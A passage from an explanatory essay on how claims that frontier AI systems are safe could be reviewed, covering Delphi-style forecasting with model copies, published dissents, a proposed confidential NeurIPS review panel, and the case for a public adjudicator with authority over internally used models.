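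In the Delphi method, experts separately estimate a probability, see a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and then revise their estimates, usually over several rounds. Barrett and colleagues tried this with 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small language model from 2024, in place of the experts. On 100 forecasting questions, the copies tended to be wrong more often when they disagreed more, though this result just missed the usual level of statistical significance. Disagreement among reviewers may therefore be a useful warning. But copies of one model have the same blind spots, so agreement among 50 of them is much weaker evidence than agreement among 50 people with different training.

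Courts let judges who disagree with a ruling publish a dissent. Anthropic's pilot came close to this by publishing two critical reviews alongside a report whose authors did not accept every point in them. A dissent takes little effort to publish, and it lets a later panel start from the objection when new evidence arrives. It may also make a decision look weak, so officials have a reason to dislike dissents, but everyone else has a reason to want possible weaknesses made public.

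### A confidential panel

Reviewers often can't publish the evidence they need to discuss. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) proposes a panel to review such evidence at NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences. A paper claiming that an advanced model is safe enough would have to list each such claim and the evidence needed to check it. If releasing the evidence would be dangerous, it would go instead to the panel of five to seven academics, staff of government AI safety institutes and independent evaluators.

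Panel members would serve for three years. They would have to withdraw from a case if they had written a paper with the authors in the past five years or taken money from the company in the past two. Experts from industry could advise but not vote. The panel would publish a statement of 200 to 500 words on whether the evidence was adequate, with any caveats. If the authors would not show their evidence even in confidence, the paper could mention the claim but not use it to argue that a model is below a danger threshold or fit for release.

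Unlike the reviewers of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, this panel would have the power to refuse. Authors who did not accept its judgement would get a weaker label on their paper, and those who had asked for confidential review in bad faith would have the paper rejected. Authors could appeal. The panel would rule only on the evidence in the paper, and the company could release the model whatever the panel thought.

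Vishwarupe and colleagues discuss the objections that few people are qualified to sit on such a panel, that many of them have links to the companies, and that sensitive material could leak. They answer with the rules on withdrawal and with logs of who opened which file. But by barring recent co-authors, the rules could exclude a large share of the few people who understand the evidence.

A company could also avoid the panel by publishing on its own website, where most of these safety arguments already appear. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that a company's refusal to show its evidence even in confidence is information about the claim. As with the pump's motor logs, this inference is strong only if honest companies would have little reason to refuse. A smaller flaw is that the panel's statement need not include dissents, so readers might not learn whether the panel split five to two.

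The pilot is small enough to try, since it would handle at most five papers a year and take 200 to 300 hours of the members' time.

### Whether the adjudicator should be public

The best reason for a public adjudicator is that companies and the public stand to lose different amounts from a wrong approval. If wrongly approving a system does 999 times as much harm as rightly approving it does good, then by the earlier formula the public should require a probability of safety above 0.999. A company that gets the whole benefit but bears only a tenth of the harm should require only 99.9 / (99.9 + 1), or about 0.990. If the true probability is 0.995, honest directors will approve a system that the public should refuse. The gap disappears if the company's share of the benefit is as small as its share of the harm, but in a catastrophe bankruptcy limits the company's losses and leaves other people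 to bear the rest.

A public body could also settle questions that companies say are not theirs to answer. Google DeepMind has written that whether a given harm is severe "isn't a matter for Google DeepMind to decide" but a question for society. The reviewers of its safety case replied that, until society decides, the company must at least say what scale of harm it means. An adjudicator with legal authority could set one definition of severe harm for every developer, so developers could not choose a reviewer whose definition suited them.

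However, a public adjudicator would need people who can judge the evidence, and they are scarce and well paid elsewhere. A slow adjudicator would delay useful systems, and a politically motivated one could punish a company for reasons unrelated to safety. Approval might also make everyone else less careful, as the independent adviser's signature did for the Nimrod.

Scarce expertise matters less if the adjudicator does not have to repeat the analysis. Judges in patent cases are rarely engineers, and they rely on the two sides to explain and attack the evidence. But the challengers would then need the expertise, as well as funding from someone other than the developer, access to the models, and enough time for several rounds of argument.

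A cautious start would be to let a public body return an incomplete safety case and forbid the system's use until the developer completes it. This takes much less expertise than deciding whether the system is safe, because the body only has to check that the case identifies the system, its users and the harms it covers, and includes answers to the challengers' objections. The Gemini reviewers found enough gaps on a first reading to justify sending that case back. A complete case can still be wrong, so the body would eventually need authority to refuse one on its merits, with published reasons and a right of appeal to a court.

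The adjudicator's authority would also have to cover models that companies use only internally. Some of the people Mills spoke to want to keep the strongest models inside the companies, but an Anthropic spokesperson told her that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". The August risk report discloses that Anthropic has a model more capable than Mythos 5 and does not plan to release it. A body that ruled only on public releases would never see that model's safety case.
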